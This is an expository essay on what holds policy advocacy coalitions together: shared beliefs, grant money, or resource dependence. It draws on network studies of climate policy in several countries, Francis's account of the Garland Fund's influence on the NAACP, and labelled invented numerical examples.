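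A funder can use the same amount of money to make groups depend on each other or compete. A joint grant that pays one group for legal work and another for local organising makes them useful to each other. A competition for a single grant turns allies into rivals, even if the foundation chose the applicants for their shared beliefs.

Fenger and Klok applied their hypothesis to the debate over oil and gas leasing on the US outer continental shelf, the same field that Schlager had used to criticise the framework. They concluded that considering interdependence helped explain significantly more about the behaviour of single actors and coalitions. One dispute can't show how much dependence matters in general. But unlike a simple choice between money and belief, their approach can explain why some groups that agree work closely together and others hardly at all.

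### Six groups and one grant

Each member's decision to stay can depend on how many others stay. The following example is invented and uses arbitrary units. Suppose a group remains in a coalition as long as

v × (share of members remaining) + g ≥ c

Here v is the value the group puts on the cause, g is its grant and c is the cost of membership. A smaller coalition is less likely to win, so the example assumes that the benefit is proportional to the share of members who remain.

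Six groups value the cause at 14, 12, 9, 7, 4 and 2. Each has a grant of 8 and a cost of 10. The table shows what each group gets from staying.

| Value on the cause (v) | With the grant, six members | Without the grant, six members | Without the grant, two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22, stays | 14, stays | 4.7, leaves |
| 12 | 20, stays | 12, stays | 4, leaves |
| 9 | 17, stays | 9, leaves | |
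| 7 | 15, stays | 7, leaves | |
| 4 | 12, stays | 4, leaves | |
| 2 | 10, stays | 2, leaves | |

With the grant, all six groups stay. When the funder removes it, the four groups with the lowest values leave. The remaining two would have stayed in a coalition of six without any money, but a coalition of two isn't worth it to them, so they leave too, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

If all six groups value the cause at 12, they all stay without the grant, because 12 is more than the cost of 10.

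This result comes from the strength of the groups' commitment, not their agreement. The original six had an average value of 8, and if each had exactly 8, they would all leave as soon as the grant ended. If every group had a value of 12 and one closed for an unrelated reason, the other five would each get exactly 10 and stay. If two closed, the other four would each get only 8 and leave.

A gradual cut can also mislead a funder. If the original grant falls from 8 to 6, the groups with values of 4 and 2 leave and the other four stay. A second cut of the same size, to 4, drives out all four, not the two or so the funder might expect from the first cut. The group with a value of 7 leaves first, which makes the coalition too small for the group with a value of 9, and then the last two leave.

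The example assumes that a group gets nothing from the coalition after it leaves. In practice, the group would still benefit from any law that the others won, which would make leaving more tempting than it is in the example. The example also treats v as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that groups come to care more about the cause, or about each other, while the grant lasts.

### What defenders of the belief account reply

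Sabatier and Weible accept that self-interest has some influence, but argue that it matters more for some coalition members than for others. They cite Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair's study of offshore oil, which indicated that it was more important for material groups than for purposive ones. If so, theories based on material incentives should work better for trade associations than for environmental charities.

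This is a good reply to the claim that everyone joins for the money, but it is less convincing about dependence. A charity can care deeply about a cause and still be unable to pay for a coalition, while a trade association can often cover the cost from its members' dues. In the example above, a group that values membership at 14 finds it worth the cost of 10, but can't stay if it has only 5 in the bank. The groups least motivated by money may therefore be the ones that most need a patron.

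Defenders can also point to evidence that people cooperate more than self-interest predicts. Schlager herself describes an experiment in which people could keep a reward or contribute it to others, and always did better by keeping it. On average, 84% contributed when everyone in their group had promised to cooperate, compared with 58% when not everyone had. She took this as a reason to keep the framework's richer picture of human motives. But a promise in a single laboratory session is much easier to keep than a commitment to years of meetings.

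William Leach and Sabatier compared the two approaches more directly in a 2005 study of watershed partnerships. According to Sabatier and Weible, a model of the individual similar to the one in the framework was slightly better than Ostrom's approach at predicting the partnerships' success. But a model that predicts whether a partnership succeeds may not predict whether a coalition survives without its funder.

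Another way to answer the objection is to treat self-interest as a kind of belief, as Pechmann and Hinkel do with their "material beliefs". This lets researchers study both motives in the same case. But if wanting a grant counts as a belief, then shared beliefs hold every coalition together by definition, and even a coalition that broke up after losing its funding would not be evidence against that claim. Researchers testing the two accounts against each other have to keep beliefs about the policy separate from an interest in being paid.

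Schlager offered her hypotheses as additions to the framework's original twelve, and she agreed that collective action problems are much easier to overcome when people share beliefs. Her disagreement with Sabatier is partly about how much cooperation there is to explain. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith answered that much of this cooperation is weak coordination, which takes little effort.

Suppose the original groups in the six-group example lose their grant, but instead of keeping up a joint plan at a cost of 10, they only follow each other's work and adjust their own, at a cost of 3. The group with a value of 2 leaves. The other five stay, including the group with a value of 4, which gets about 3.3 from a coalition of five.

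## The case that working together creates shared beliefs

Suppose that, in the example of six groups and one grant, three years of meetings lead the four groups that valued the cause at 9, 7, 4 and 2 to value it at 10. All six then stay when the grant ends, because each values the cause at no less than the 10 that membership costs. The patron's money would have given the members time to develop the beliefs that now hold them together.

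The change has to reach nearly everyone. If the least committed group gets only as far as 8, it leaves. The coalition is then too small to keep the three groups at 10, and once they leave, it is too small to keep the last two.

On this third account, shared beliefs do sustain coalitions, as Sabatier argued, but cooperation helps produce those beliefs. Through what network researchers call *social influence*, an organisation's beliefs become more like those of the organisations it deals with. In the opposite process, *belief homophily*, actors tend to coordinate with others who hold similar beliefs. Either process leaves allies in agreement. *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration* (Karimo, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) links agreement to collaboration in the climate policy of 11 countries, but the link alone doesn't show which came first. To find out,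 researchers have to follow the same organisations for years, and few have done so.

### Two decades of Swiss climate policy

*The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination* (Kammerer and Ingold, 2025) follows Swiss climate policy from 2004 to 2022. During those years, business interests blocked a levy on motor fuels, and voters rejected an ambitious revision of the main climate law, the CO2 Act. The government then turned to funding incentives, which led to a new Climate Protection Act in 2023.

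The data on coordination come from surveys in 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2022, in which parties, business associations, campaign groups and research bodies named their close collaborators. Two organisations counted as tied if either named the other.

Kammerer and Ingold took beliefs from a different source, the written comments that the Swiss government requests on draft laws. They coded what organisations wrote in 2004, 2009 and 2022, scoring each belief from 1 (strong agreement) to 4 (strong disagreement). Seven were policy core beliefs, such as how serious the problem is and how far the state should intervene. Another four to eight were secondary beliefs about particular instruments, which changed from one draft law to the next. Using separate sources was a good choice because people who report both their views and their allies in one survey may make the two match.

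Kammerer and Ingold then calculated how similar each pair of organisations was. In its simplest form, the measure divides the gap between their scores on each belief by the largest possible gap (3), averages the results, and subtracts that average from 1. Two organisations that match on six core beliefs and differ by one point on the seventh have a similarity of about 0.95. They treated the most similar quarter of pairs in each period as sharing beliefs. Because this cut-off is relative, a pair can enter that quarter when other pairs drift apart, even if neither organisation's beliefs have changed.

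To separate homophily from influence, they used a *stochastic actor-oriented model*, which simulates how a network changes between surveys. The simulation breaks the intervening years into many small steps. At each step one organisation can add a tie, drop one or leave things as they are, and its choice depends on a score:

f = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + …

Each s counts some feature of the network around the organisation, such as how many of its partners share its beliefs, and each β is that feature's weight. The software starts with rough weights, simulates the changes, and adjusts the weights until the simulations fit the observed networks.

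Kammerer and Ingold modelled coordination and shared beliefs as two networks, each of which could affect changes in the other. If organisations choose partners who already agree with them, new coordination should appear between those that already shared beliefs, whereas if partners grow alike, new agreement should appear among those that already coordinated. The data cover only three points in time, so the order of changes between those points is inferred from the model.

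| Effect | Estimate (standard error) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that share beliefs go on to coordinate | 1.131 (0.374) | Clear support |
| An organisation comes to share beliefs with its partners' like-minded allies | 0.235 (0.067) | Clear support |
| Two organisations that coordinate come to share beliefs directly | −0.470 (0.656) | No detectable effect |

On the usual reading of such models, an estimate of 1.131 means that shared beliefs roughly triple the odds of a coordination tie, other things being equal. The standard error is large, so the true multiple could plausibly be from 1.5 to 6.5.

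Kammerer and Ingold concluded that coordination and shared beliefs reinforce each other over time, but their evidence that coordination affects beliefs is indirect. They could not detect partners' beliefs becoming more alike, and they dropped that effect from the final model because it made the estimation unstable. They did find that an organisation that works with one member of a like-minded group tends to move towards the beliefs of the other members. If organisation A coordinates with B, and B shares beliefs with C, A becomes more likely to share beliefs with C. Each such intermediary raises the odds by about a quarter.

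Part of this result could be an artefact. Two organisations that both agree with a third will often agree with each other, so similar beliefs cluster anyway. Kammerer and Ingold allowed for clustering in the coordination network but not in the belief network, because too many overlapping terms would have made the estimates unreliable. They report comparable results from a check that tracked individual beliefs instead of overall similarity, which makes the problem less worrying.

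The data also have large gaps. The three surveys covered 29, 47 and 36 organisations, out of 79 that appeared in at least one. Only about a tenth of the coordination ties present in either 2004–05 or 2010–11 existed at both dates, though some of that turnover is probably due to different organisations taking part. Kammerer and Ingold also had to leave out government agencies, which run the consultations and don't comment in them.

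Another result goes against Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's expectation that policy core beliefs draw organisations together more than secondary beliefs do. The estimate was 1.176 for policy core beliefs and 1.380 for secondary beliefs, though the margins of error are too wide to rank them. Kammerer and Ingold suggest that years of negotiating over details may bring organisations together and eventually align their policy core beliefs as well. This would be encouraging for a patron whose grantees agree on little except a few practical measures. But Kammerer and Ingold estimated the two kinds of belief in separate models, so they did not test whether agreement on details leads to agreement on fundamentals.

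The study covers cooperation in general and has no data on grants. Its practical advice is that authorities can create open, inclusive venues where organisations meet, which can increase coordination and, in the longer run, make belief change more likely. A foundation that pays for meetings does something similar. However, a group that attends because its grant requires it may take its partners' views less seriously than one that chose to come.

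### Partners who change each other's minds

In *Policy learning as complex contagion*, Gronow, Brockhaus and colleagues (2021) looked for organisations that changed their minds. They studied REDD+, a market-based United Nations initiative to reduce forest loss in tropical countries. They surveyed organisations in Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam in 2010–12 and again in 2015–16, and analysed the 97 that answered both times.

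In each round, respondents rated four statements on a scale from 1 to 5, including that REDD+ is an effective way to cut emissions and that it is fair. Gronow and colleagues averaged the ratings and tried to explain how the average changed. They drew on Centola and Macy's 2007 idea of *complex contagion*. A single contact can pass on news of a job, but people adopt a value-laden belief only when several contacts reinforce it.

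The measure for each organisation was the number of its partners that were more positive about REDD+ than it was, minus the number that were more negative. Each one-partner increase in this difference was associated with a rise of about 0.10 points in Indonesia and 0.07 in Vietnam. An Indonesian organisation with a difference of five would therefore move up by about half a point. In Brazil the estimate was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

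Gronow and colleagues think that conflict explains the difference. Brazilians were already divided over carbon offsetting and indigenous rights, and organisations in a polarised dispute may be immune to this kind of persuasion. Brazil's forest policies were also older and better established, so the study can't show whether the conflict or the maturity of the field kept beliefs from changing. Either explanation would suggest to a patron that paid cooperation is more likely to change beliefs in a young field where people have not yet taken firm sides.

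The result has a statistical weakness because the regressions don't adjust for an organisation's first score. An organisation with an unusually low first score will tend to have many partners with higher scores. If its score was low partly by chance, perhaps because a pessimistic official filled in the form, it will tend to rise next time whatever the partners think. But the same thing should have happened in Brazil, where the effect was weak, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. The method also adds up partners one at a time, so it can't show that an organisation needs several of them before its beliefs change, which is the distinctive claim of complex contagion.

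Organisations' views moved towards those of their partners, whether the partners were sceptical or enthusiastic. A foundation that pays one convinced group to meet with four doubtful ones may therefore end up with five doubtful groups. The study does include a setting with outside money, since international donors supported REDD+ in Vietnam, but Gronow and colleagues didn't compare organisations that received money with those that didn't.

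*Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy* (Henry, Dietz and Sweeney, 2021) provides the main contrary evidence. It compared beliefs and contacts in 1985 and 2000, with a sample of 223, and found strong homophily but relatively weak learning from contacts. Gronow and colleagues object that the study measured learning by whether an organisation's beliefs changed after it hired someone from another organisation, and that one recruit is unlikely to change a whole organisation's position. That is a reasonable objection to the measure, but it doesn't show that learning was stronger. For now, there is firmer evidence that organisations choose like-minded partners than that partners' beliefs become more similar. The surveys in all these studies were also years apart, so they can't show whether beliefs would change during a two-year grant.

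### When interests converge

Organisations can come to want the same policy without changing one another's beliefs, as the German dispute over munitions dumped at sea illustrates. According to Pechmann and Hinkel, a single coalition dominated the subsystem at first. Competing coalitions then appeared, and the subsystem became adversarial. It became collaborative once material beliefs, such as the hope of money or influence, aligned with environmental protection.

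A hypothetical coastal town might keep quiet about munitions because it fears a large bill and bad publicity for its beaches. If the national government then offers to pay for clearance, and local firms expect contracts, the town could join the environmentalists because its interests have changed, even though it has learned nothing new about the risk.

In Pechmann and Hinkel's account, motives converged before the collaborative coalitions formed, so the case is weak support for the idea that cooperation creates beliefs. It does suggest that a patron could also use money to change what potential allies stand to gain from a policy. An alliance formed this way could outlast the patron as long as the policy still benefits the allies.

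Pechmann and Hinkel relied partly on interviews, and people who changed their position because of money have a reason to describe the change as concern for the sea. If some did so, the study would overstate how far public motives had spread.

### When the patron's beliefs replace the group's

If working together can change what groups believe, whoever pays for the work may influence how those beliefs change. In a 1986 study of foundation grants and Black protest in the United States, the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert argued that foundations mostly reacted to protest already under way, and that their money then channelled the movement towards professional organisations.

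Channelling can change a movement without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation funds the lawyers but not the marchers, the lawyers' organisations grow and the movement looks more moderate. A defender of the foundations could reply that protest also declines for other reasons, and that professional organisations can protect what protest has won. Judging that reply would require knowing what would have happened to the movement without the grants.

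In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis (2019) makes a stronger claim about a single organisation. She describes *movement capture*, in which private funders use their money to influence civil rights organisations' decisions. She adapted the idea from economists' work on how firms capture their regulators. She expects funders to have the most influence when an organisation is young and has few other sources of money, or when its finances are unstable.

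Her case is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which in the 1910s and 1920s focused mainly on stopping lynching and mob violence. It helped get an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, but the bill died in the Senate. In 1923 it won a Supreme Court ruling, *Moore v. Dempsey*, that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair.

The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, supported the anti-lynching campaign with grants of $2,500 and $865.50. Its founder, Charles Garland, had told the directors not to control the policy of any group they paid. But the directors cared most about labour and education. In 1929 the treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained that the Fund lacked a clear purpose, and he revived an old proposal for it to choose its own lines of work instead of waiting for applications. The next year the Fund made the NAACP a much larger grant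 to fight segregated education. The Fund first proposed $100,000 but later reduced the sum. A joint committee of three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP oversaw the money.

Francis read the NAACP board's minutes from 1911 to 1940 and coded how often directors discussed violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, and education rarely came up. After that, directors discussed education much more often. Francis argues that the grant caused the change, and that the NAACP concentrated on education for the rest of the century. If she is right, paid work turned into a lasting commitment, as the third account predicts, but one the patron had chosen.

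In Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Captures Social Movements*, Francis describes the popular version of this history, in which a foundation and a Black civil rights organisation joined forces and changed the law on segregated schools. She says she likes the story but it isn't accurate. An organiser writing in The Forge takes her article and Evan Faulkenbury's book *Poll Power* as evidence that funders and the movement influenced each other.

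Some of Francis's evidence fits mutual influence. James Weldon Johnson, one of the two NAACP members on the joint committee, was also a director of the Garland Fund, which gave the NAACP some influence within the Fund. But he was the only Black director, and the Fund's members could outvote him on the committee. Before the large grant, the NAACP had also already decided to do more legal work. In February 1923 its board considered a proposal for a legal defence fund of $25,000 to $50,000. This makes it harder to argue that the Fund caused the NAACP's turn to the courts, though it doesn't explain why the cases came to be about schools.

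The minutes are good evidence of how the directors spent their time but weaker evidence of what they believed, because a board that has accepted a large grant for work on schools has to discuss schools. Showing that the patron's beliefs had replaced the group's would require evidence that NAACP leaders came to see segregated schools as a greater obstacle than lynching. Capture in Francis's sense concerns the agenda, so it doesn't require this change in belief. When the money ends, an organisation with a captured agenda could return to its old priorities, but it wouldn't want to if its beliefs had also changed.

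### Why agreement after a grant proves little

Foundations tend to fund groups they like. The Garland Fund described the NAACP as "strong, militant, alert, solid". It disdained the business ties of the National Urban League, another Black organisation, and saw that the radical groups it considered had few members. If a researcher had asked the NAACP and the Fund about capitalism in 1935 and found that they agreed, the grants would have been a poor explanation for the agreement, because a similar outlook had helped the NAACP to win them.

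This *selection problem* affects any claim that grants create shared beliefs. In an invented example, a foundation rates ten applicant groups from 1 to 5 on how much they agree with it and funds the five that agree most. Three years later, it rates all ten again.

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five funded groups | 4.2 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Five rejected groups | 2.8 | 3.0 | +0.2 |

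The foundation's grantees were already 1.4 points closer to its views than the other groups were before it paid anyone, and the gap was the same in the later ratings. Both sets of groups moved by 0.2, perhaps because of something in the news, and there is no sign that the grants had any effect. If the foundation looks only at the later ratings, it may credit the grants for the gap.

Comparing the changes is better than comparing the final ratings, but it can still mislead. A foundation may pick groups whose beliefs were already moving toward its own and would have kept doing so without the money. Applicants also know what the foundation wants to hear. If they exaggerate their agreement to win the grant, a real change in their beliefs will look smaller than it is. If they are candid when they apply and start flattering the foundation once it pays them, their beliefs will appear to change when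 they haven't. Statements that groups made to other audiences, before they applied and after the grant ended, are therefore better evidence.

Kammerer and Ingold's model separates organisations that choose like-minded partners from organisations that become like-minded through cooperation, but it doesn't include a third party that brings the partners together. If a foundation picked two groups because they already agreed, then paid them to meet, the groups would appear to have chosen each other.

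A foundation could produce better evidence from its own files. If it ranks applicants and funds them in order until the budget runs out, the groups just above and just below the cut-off should be similar in most respects, including their beliefs. If their beliefs still differed after the grants ended, that would be good evidence that the money had changed what the funded groups believed. The comparison would show little about the top-ranked applicants, which probably agreed with the foundation from the start.

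## Who works with whom: shared beliefs against power and resources

Organisations work mostly with those that agree with them, according to the *belief homophily hypothesis*, or with those that control what they need, according to resource dependence theory. Researchers have tested the two ideas against each other by asking members of a policy subsystem whom they work with. Most asked only once, so their results can't show whether agreement or cooperation came first, but they can show whether allies agree more than chance would produce and whether powerful organisations attract more partners.

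### How a network study works

Researchers first decide which organisations belong to the subsystem. For their study of climate policy in 11 countries, Karimo and colleagues listed the organisations in each country using local knowledge, earlier research and news coverage, then refined the lists with outside experts. They asked each organisation which of the others it had a long-term, mutual collaboration with on climate policy, and which were especially influential. One person answered for each organisation and also rated 30 to 67 statements, depending on the country, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

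The wording of the first question matters because asking who talks to whom would make opponents look closer than asking who works with whom. Karimo and colleagues cite a study of a fracking dispute in the United States, in which most organisations stayed in contact with some they distrusted, to watch them or change their minds.

The distance between two organisations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their ratings. Two organisations that differ by one point on four of ten statements are 2 apart. Two that differ by four points on only one statement are 4 apart, so one complete disagreement counts for more than four mild ones. Karimo and colleagues converted the distances into similarity scores, from 0 for the most distant pair in a country to 1 for a pair with identical answers. If the most distant pair were 8 apart, the two pairs above would score 0.75 and 0.5.

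An ordinary regression would treat each tie as a separate event, but ties affect one another. Organisations tend to reciprocate, to work with their partners' partners and to favour whoever is already popular. An *exponential random graph model* allows for these habits while estimating how much beliefs and influence matter. In simplified form:

log-odds of a tie = a + b × similarity + c × influence + network habits

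Suppose a is −3, b and c are both 1, and network habits have no effect. Influence is 1 if an organisation considers its potential partner influential and 0 if it doesn't. These invented numbers give the following chances of a tie.

| | Partner not seen as influential | Partner seen as influential |
|---|---|---|
| Similar beliefs (0.8) | 10% | 23% |
| Distant beliefs (0.3) | 6% | 15% |

Influence and beliefs have the same weight, but influence makes more difference here because the partners differ by a full point on influence and only half a point on beliefs. The weights alone can't show which predicts cooperation better, because that also depends on how much the organisations in a subsystem differ on each.

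### Agreement and influence in the same study

Weible's 2005 study of Californian marine protected areas, which used 2002 data, was an early direct comparison. Its passage on unequal relationships in *Resource Dependency Theory* describes them as "independent of belief similarities". Weible found that coordination followed shared beliefs, but Karimo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that perceived influence can affect how often others name an organisation as a partner.

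Henry (2011), in *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks*, surveyed 506 people in regional planning in five parts of California. He found that they avoided people with different beliefs and formed ties with people who shared theirs. They did not seek out influential partners across the whole network, though power-seeking may have shaped ties among people who already agreed. If so, beliefs limit an organisation's choice of partners, and influence affects which of them it picks.

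In *Political Homophily and Collaboration in Regional Planning Networks*, Gerber, Henry and Lubell compared local governments by their constituents' party loyalties and voting behaviour, so officials could not skew the comparison by stating views that matched their alliances. Governments with politically similar constituents were more likely to collaborate on planning. This supports homophily in a broad sense, but residents' votes are only a rough guide to what a planning department believes about roads or housing.

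Karimo and colleagues included both beliefs and influence in their models. The table shows their estimates for belief similarity on the ten statements with the widest spread of answers in each country. The last column compares the odds of a tie between two organisations with identical answers with the odds for the two whose answers were furthest apart.

| Country | Organisations | Estimate (standard error) | Odds multiplied by about |
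|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 72 | 2.710 (0.434) | 15 |
| South Korea | 87 | 1.718 (0.308) | 5.6 |
| Brazil | 62 | 1.673 (0.282) | 5.3 |
| Australia | 43 | 1.586 (0.459) | 4.9 |
| Sweden | 69 | 0.983 (0.269) | 2.7 |
| Finland | 82 | 0.971 (0.165) | 2.6 |
| Czech Republic | 91 | 0.845 (0.191) | 2.3 |
| Portugal | 57 | 0.833 (0.418) | 2.3 |
| Germany | 51 | 0.717 (0.276) | 2.0 |
| Ireland | 52 | 0.529 (0.269) | 1.7 |
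| Taiwan | 87 | 0.400 (0.228) | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The multiples compare pairs at opposite ends of the scale. For two Finnish pairs half the scale apart, the odds of working together differ by a factor of only about 1.6. Response rates ranged from 45% in Australia, where seven of the ten most influential organisations did not answer, to 91% in Ireland. The overall results were similar when Karimo and colleagues left Australia out.

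In all 11 countries, organisations were also more likely to name a partner they considered influential. The partner's general reputation, measured by how many other organisations called it influential, made a clear difference in only five: Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Portugal. Karimo and colleagues read the result for all 11 countries as consistent with resource dependence. But an organisation may also consider its partner influential because it sees the partner's work up close, and the weaker result for general reputation is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

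The evidence supports a modest version of the homophily hypothesis, in which organisations that agree are more likely to work together even after allowing for influence and common network patterns. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that power doesn't matter.

### Agreement on what?

Two climate organisations can agree on most things and still be opponents. Karimo and colleagues found that two statements were among the least divisive in every country they studied: that climate change is occurring, and that human activity is an important cause. Agreement on these points was too common to indicate much about who worked with whom. Nuclear power was among the ten most divisive issues in nine of the 11 countries. The exceptions were Germany, which had recently decided to phase it out, and Portugal, which had no reactors.

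Similarity on the ten divisive statements had the largest estimate in five countries. In the other six, similarity in broader beliefs about the problem or in views on particular policy instruments had an equal or larger estimate, and many of the differences were smaller than the margins of error. Similarity of any kind predicted collaboration in most of the countries.

Divisive beliefs have an advantage partly because a statement can distinguish partners from strangers only if organisations answer it differently. Karimo and colleagues also offer a political explanation, which is that organisations look for allies on the points where they face opposition. Both explanations imply that researchers should ask members of an alliance about the issues their field is fighting over. If members agree only on things that everybody accepts, their shared beliefs can't explain why they joined this particular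 alliance.

Other studies also don't clearly show that the policy core beliefs Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith emphasised predict collaboration better than other beliefs do. *Belief systems and social capital as drivers of policy network structure* (Henry, Lubell and McCoy, 2011) studied land use and transport planning in four Californian regions. According to Karimo and colleagues, it found that similar beliefs predicted collaboration, but that whole belief systems seemed to matter more than the policy core. It also found that brokers held coalitions of like-minded people together by building relationships among them. Karin Ingold found in 2011 that agreement on both policy core beliefs and instruments such as a carbon tax contributed to collaboration in Swiss climate policy. Philip Leifeld argued in 2013 that instruments were what drew people together in German pension politics.

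Some of this disagreement comes from studies classifying beliefs differently. Henry, Lubell and McCoy classed the severity of a region's problems as a secondary matter, but Sabatier lists seriousness as part of the policy core. A result about "secondary beliefs" in one study may therefore count as a result about the policy core in another.

### Does conflict make beliefs matter more?

The findings could be reconciled if beliefs matter most where conflict is high, while power and resources matter more in collaborative settings. The evidence is fairly good for the claim about beliefs but much weaker for the claim about power and resources.

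Gronow, Wagner and Ylä-Anttila (2020), in *Explaining collaboration in consensual and conflictual governance networks*, compared the climate networks of Finland and Sweden. They concluded that both beliefs and a reputation for power shape collaboration where there is conflict, and that public authorities are central where there is none.

Kammerer, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *What explains collaboration in high and low conflict contexts?*, found much the same in four countries. Shared beliefs and influence were both associated with collaboration in South Korea and the United States, where conflict over climate policy was high. Neither was significant in Sweden or Switzerland, where conflict was low. On this evidence, beliefs and power both matter less when conflict falls, rather than power replacing beliefs. That makes sense if organisations want powerful allies mainly to defeat opponents.

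Karimo and colleagues' results partly agree. Public authorities attracted more partners than chance would produce in Sweden, as one would expect if officials were running a network with little conflict, but fewer in South Korea. The Swedish results conflict on beliefs, however. Kammerer and colleagues found no significant effect, while Karimo and colleagues found one for each of the three kinds of belief they measured. Kammerer and colleagues' results also conflict with earlier Swiss research, since Ingold's 2011 study and her 2014 study with Manuel Fischer both support homophily. Differences in how the studies asked about beliefs could explain these discrepancies. A real effect in a small network can also fail to reach statistical significance, so the non-significant results don't show that Swedish or Swiss organisations ignore beliefs.

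With only two countries on each side, any other difference between the two pairs could also explain the result. Low conflict also leaves less disagreement to measure, and if most organisations give similar answers, a survey can hardly detect whether they prefer partners who agree with them.

The claim about resources is more plausible for formal partnerships, such as a committee of fishermen, officials and conservationists. In 2015, John Calanni, Weible and two colleagues examined how far the homophily hypothesis applies to such partnerships. Someone has already chosen the members of a partnership, often to include opposing interests, so they have less choice about whom they work with. A fisherman who needs survey data has a reason to work with whoever has it. A mixed alliance convened by a foundation is similar, so findings from partnerships may describe it better than findings from national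 politics, where organisations choose their own allies.

### Consensus and majoritarian democracies

The political system may also affect whom organisations work with. In a *majoritarian* democracy, a bare majority can govern alone, while a *consensus* democracy requires broad agreement for major changes. Satoh and colleagues reasoned that organisations in consensus systems have to work with people who disagree with them. They tested this with answers from 551 organisations in nine countries, eight of which were also in Karimo and colleagues' study.

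For each organisation, they calculated how far its partners' beliefs were from its own on the ten most divisive statements. If an organisation rates a statement 5 and its two partners rate it 5 and 3, the differences are 0 and 2. The squares of these average 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.4. They repeated this for each statement and averaged the results, so a low figure means an organisation works mostly with partners that agree with it. They measured the political system with an index by the political scientist Arend Lijphart, which is higher for consensus democracies.

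| Country | Consensus score | Average distance from partners' beliefs | Average number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.48 | 1.15 | 18.0 |
| Sweden | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.5 |
| Japan | 0.71 | 0.77 | 7.4 |
| Germany | 0.63 | 0.98 | 12.8 |
| India | 0.63 | 1.27 | 7.9 |
| Ireland | 0.38 | 1.00 | 8.9 |
| Portugal | 0.04 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| Australia | −0.65 | 0.84 | 4.9 |
| South Korea | −1.29 | 0.78 | 7.2 |

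Organisations in the more consensual countries tended to have partners with more varied beliefs, partly because they had more partners, and a larger group is likely to include more disagreement. The pattern is loose. Sweden is the second most consensual country, but organisations there are closer in belief to their partners than the average distance of 0.95. Japan has the smallest distance of all. Satoh and colleagues attribute this to the Fukushima nuclear accident, noting that researchers surveyed Japan a year later, when energy policy had become highly controversial. This fits the view that conflict drives organisations towards those who agree with them.

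Satoh and colleagues checked whether the level of disagreement in a country was related to the level of disagreement between partners. They found no relationship, and concluded that the political system has an effect of its own. Their full model uses all 551 organisations, but the political system varies only between countries, so the comparison has only nine cases. The nine averages in the table correlate with the consensus score at about 0.58, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. Leaving out Finland or South Korea weakens the effect.

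They also expected organisations in majoritarian countries to seek out influential partners. A simple correlation supported this, but the effect wasn't significant in the full model. Organisations with more influential partners tended to have partners with more varied beliefs. This fits poorly with Henry's finding in California, where power-seeking occurred, if at all, among people who agreed. The difference may be that climate lobbyists need a hostile ministry's cooperation and regional planners don't.

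How surprising a funded alliance is depends partly on the political system. In Finland, a business association and an environmental group may work together because the system rewards it, so a grant may explain little about their cooperation. In South Korea, the same alliance would need more explanation, and money would be one possibility. Satoh and colleagues add that cooperation in consensus countries may be shallower, since ties there may be easier to set up. An alliance of 18 partners who exchange information isn't necessarily stronger than one of five who share a legal budget.

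### A reputation for influence is not a grant

None of these results show what happens when one organisation pays another. Researchers have mostly tested resource dependence by using perceived influence as a stand-in for control of resources, but an organisation can be seen as influential while controlling few resources, or the reverse.

Suppose an environment ministry decides every important climate rule but gives no grants to campaigners, while a small foundation pays the salaries of staff at six campaign groups and never speaks to a politician. Every group would call the ministry influential, but few respondents would name the foundation. It might not even be on the researchers' list, since Karimo and colleagues listed the organisations with the most influence over national climate policy. Their model has no variable for grants, so it would treat the six groups as organisations that happen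 to agree or have partners in common.

Shared partners are especially hard to interpret. In all 11 countries, two organisations were more likely to collaborate if they already had a partner in common. Trust could explain this, because people often meet through a mutual friend, but a shared funder that introduces its grantees to each other would produce the same pattern.

A network study that uses the term "resources" doesn't necessarily measure money either. Malkamäki, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Complex coalitions*, mapped what they call "resource coordination" among 96 Finnish organisations in climate politics before the Paris Agreement and 103 after it. They counted a tie when organisations reported long-term collaboration and also gave similar answers to the ten most divisive statements. This is a reasonable way to find advocacy coalitions in Sabatier's sense, as they aimed to do.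 But because every tie requires similar beliefs, these ties can't show whether beliefs or money hold the organisations together.

Karimo and colleagues, citing Lee, Rethemeyer and Park (2018), list a policy's funding context among the things that may change how much beliefs matter. This is closer to the question of whether grant money holds coalitions together, but the amount of money in a field doesn't show whether a particular group would lose its partners if a particular grant ended.

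### What evidence would settle it

A better study would use grant records rather than reputation to identify who funds whom, and would include funders that don't lobby. It would infer organisations' beliefs from what they tell other audiences, as Kammerer and Ingold did with consultation responses, and would measure conflict separately. Researchers could then sort pairs of organisations by whether they agree and whether they share a funder, and follow them after the funder leaves.

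| Pair of organisations | If shared beliefs hold them together | If money holds them together |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, same patron | Coordinate, and continue in some form afterwards | Coordinate, and mostly stop when the grant ends |
| Agree, no common patron | Coordinate too, perhaps less intensively | Seldom coordinate unless one needs the other |
| Disagree, same patron | Do little beyond what the grant requires | Coordinate until the grant ends |
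| Disagree, no common patron | Seldom coordinate | Seldom coordinate unless one needs the other |

Comparing pairs that agree but have no common funder with pairs that disagree but share one helps separate the effect of beliefs from that of grants. The pairs that disagree also allow a test of whether cooperation creates agreement. If their views become closer during the grant and they keep working together after it ends, the money has done more than get them to take part.

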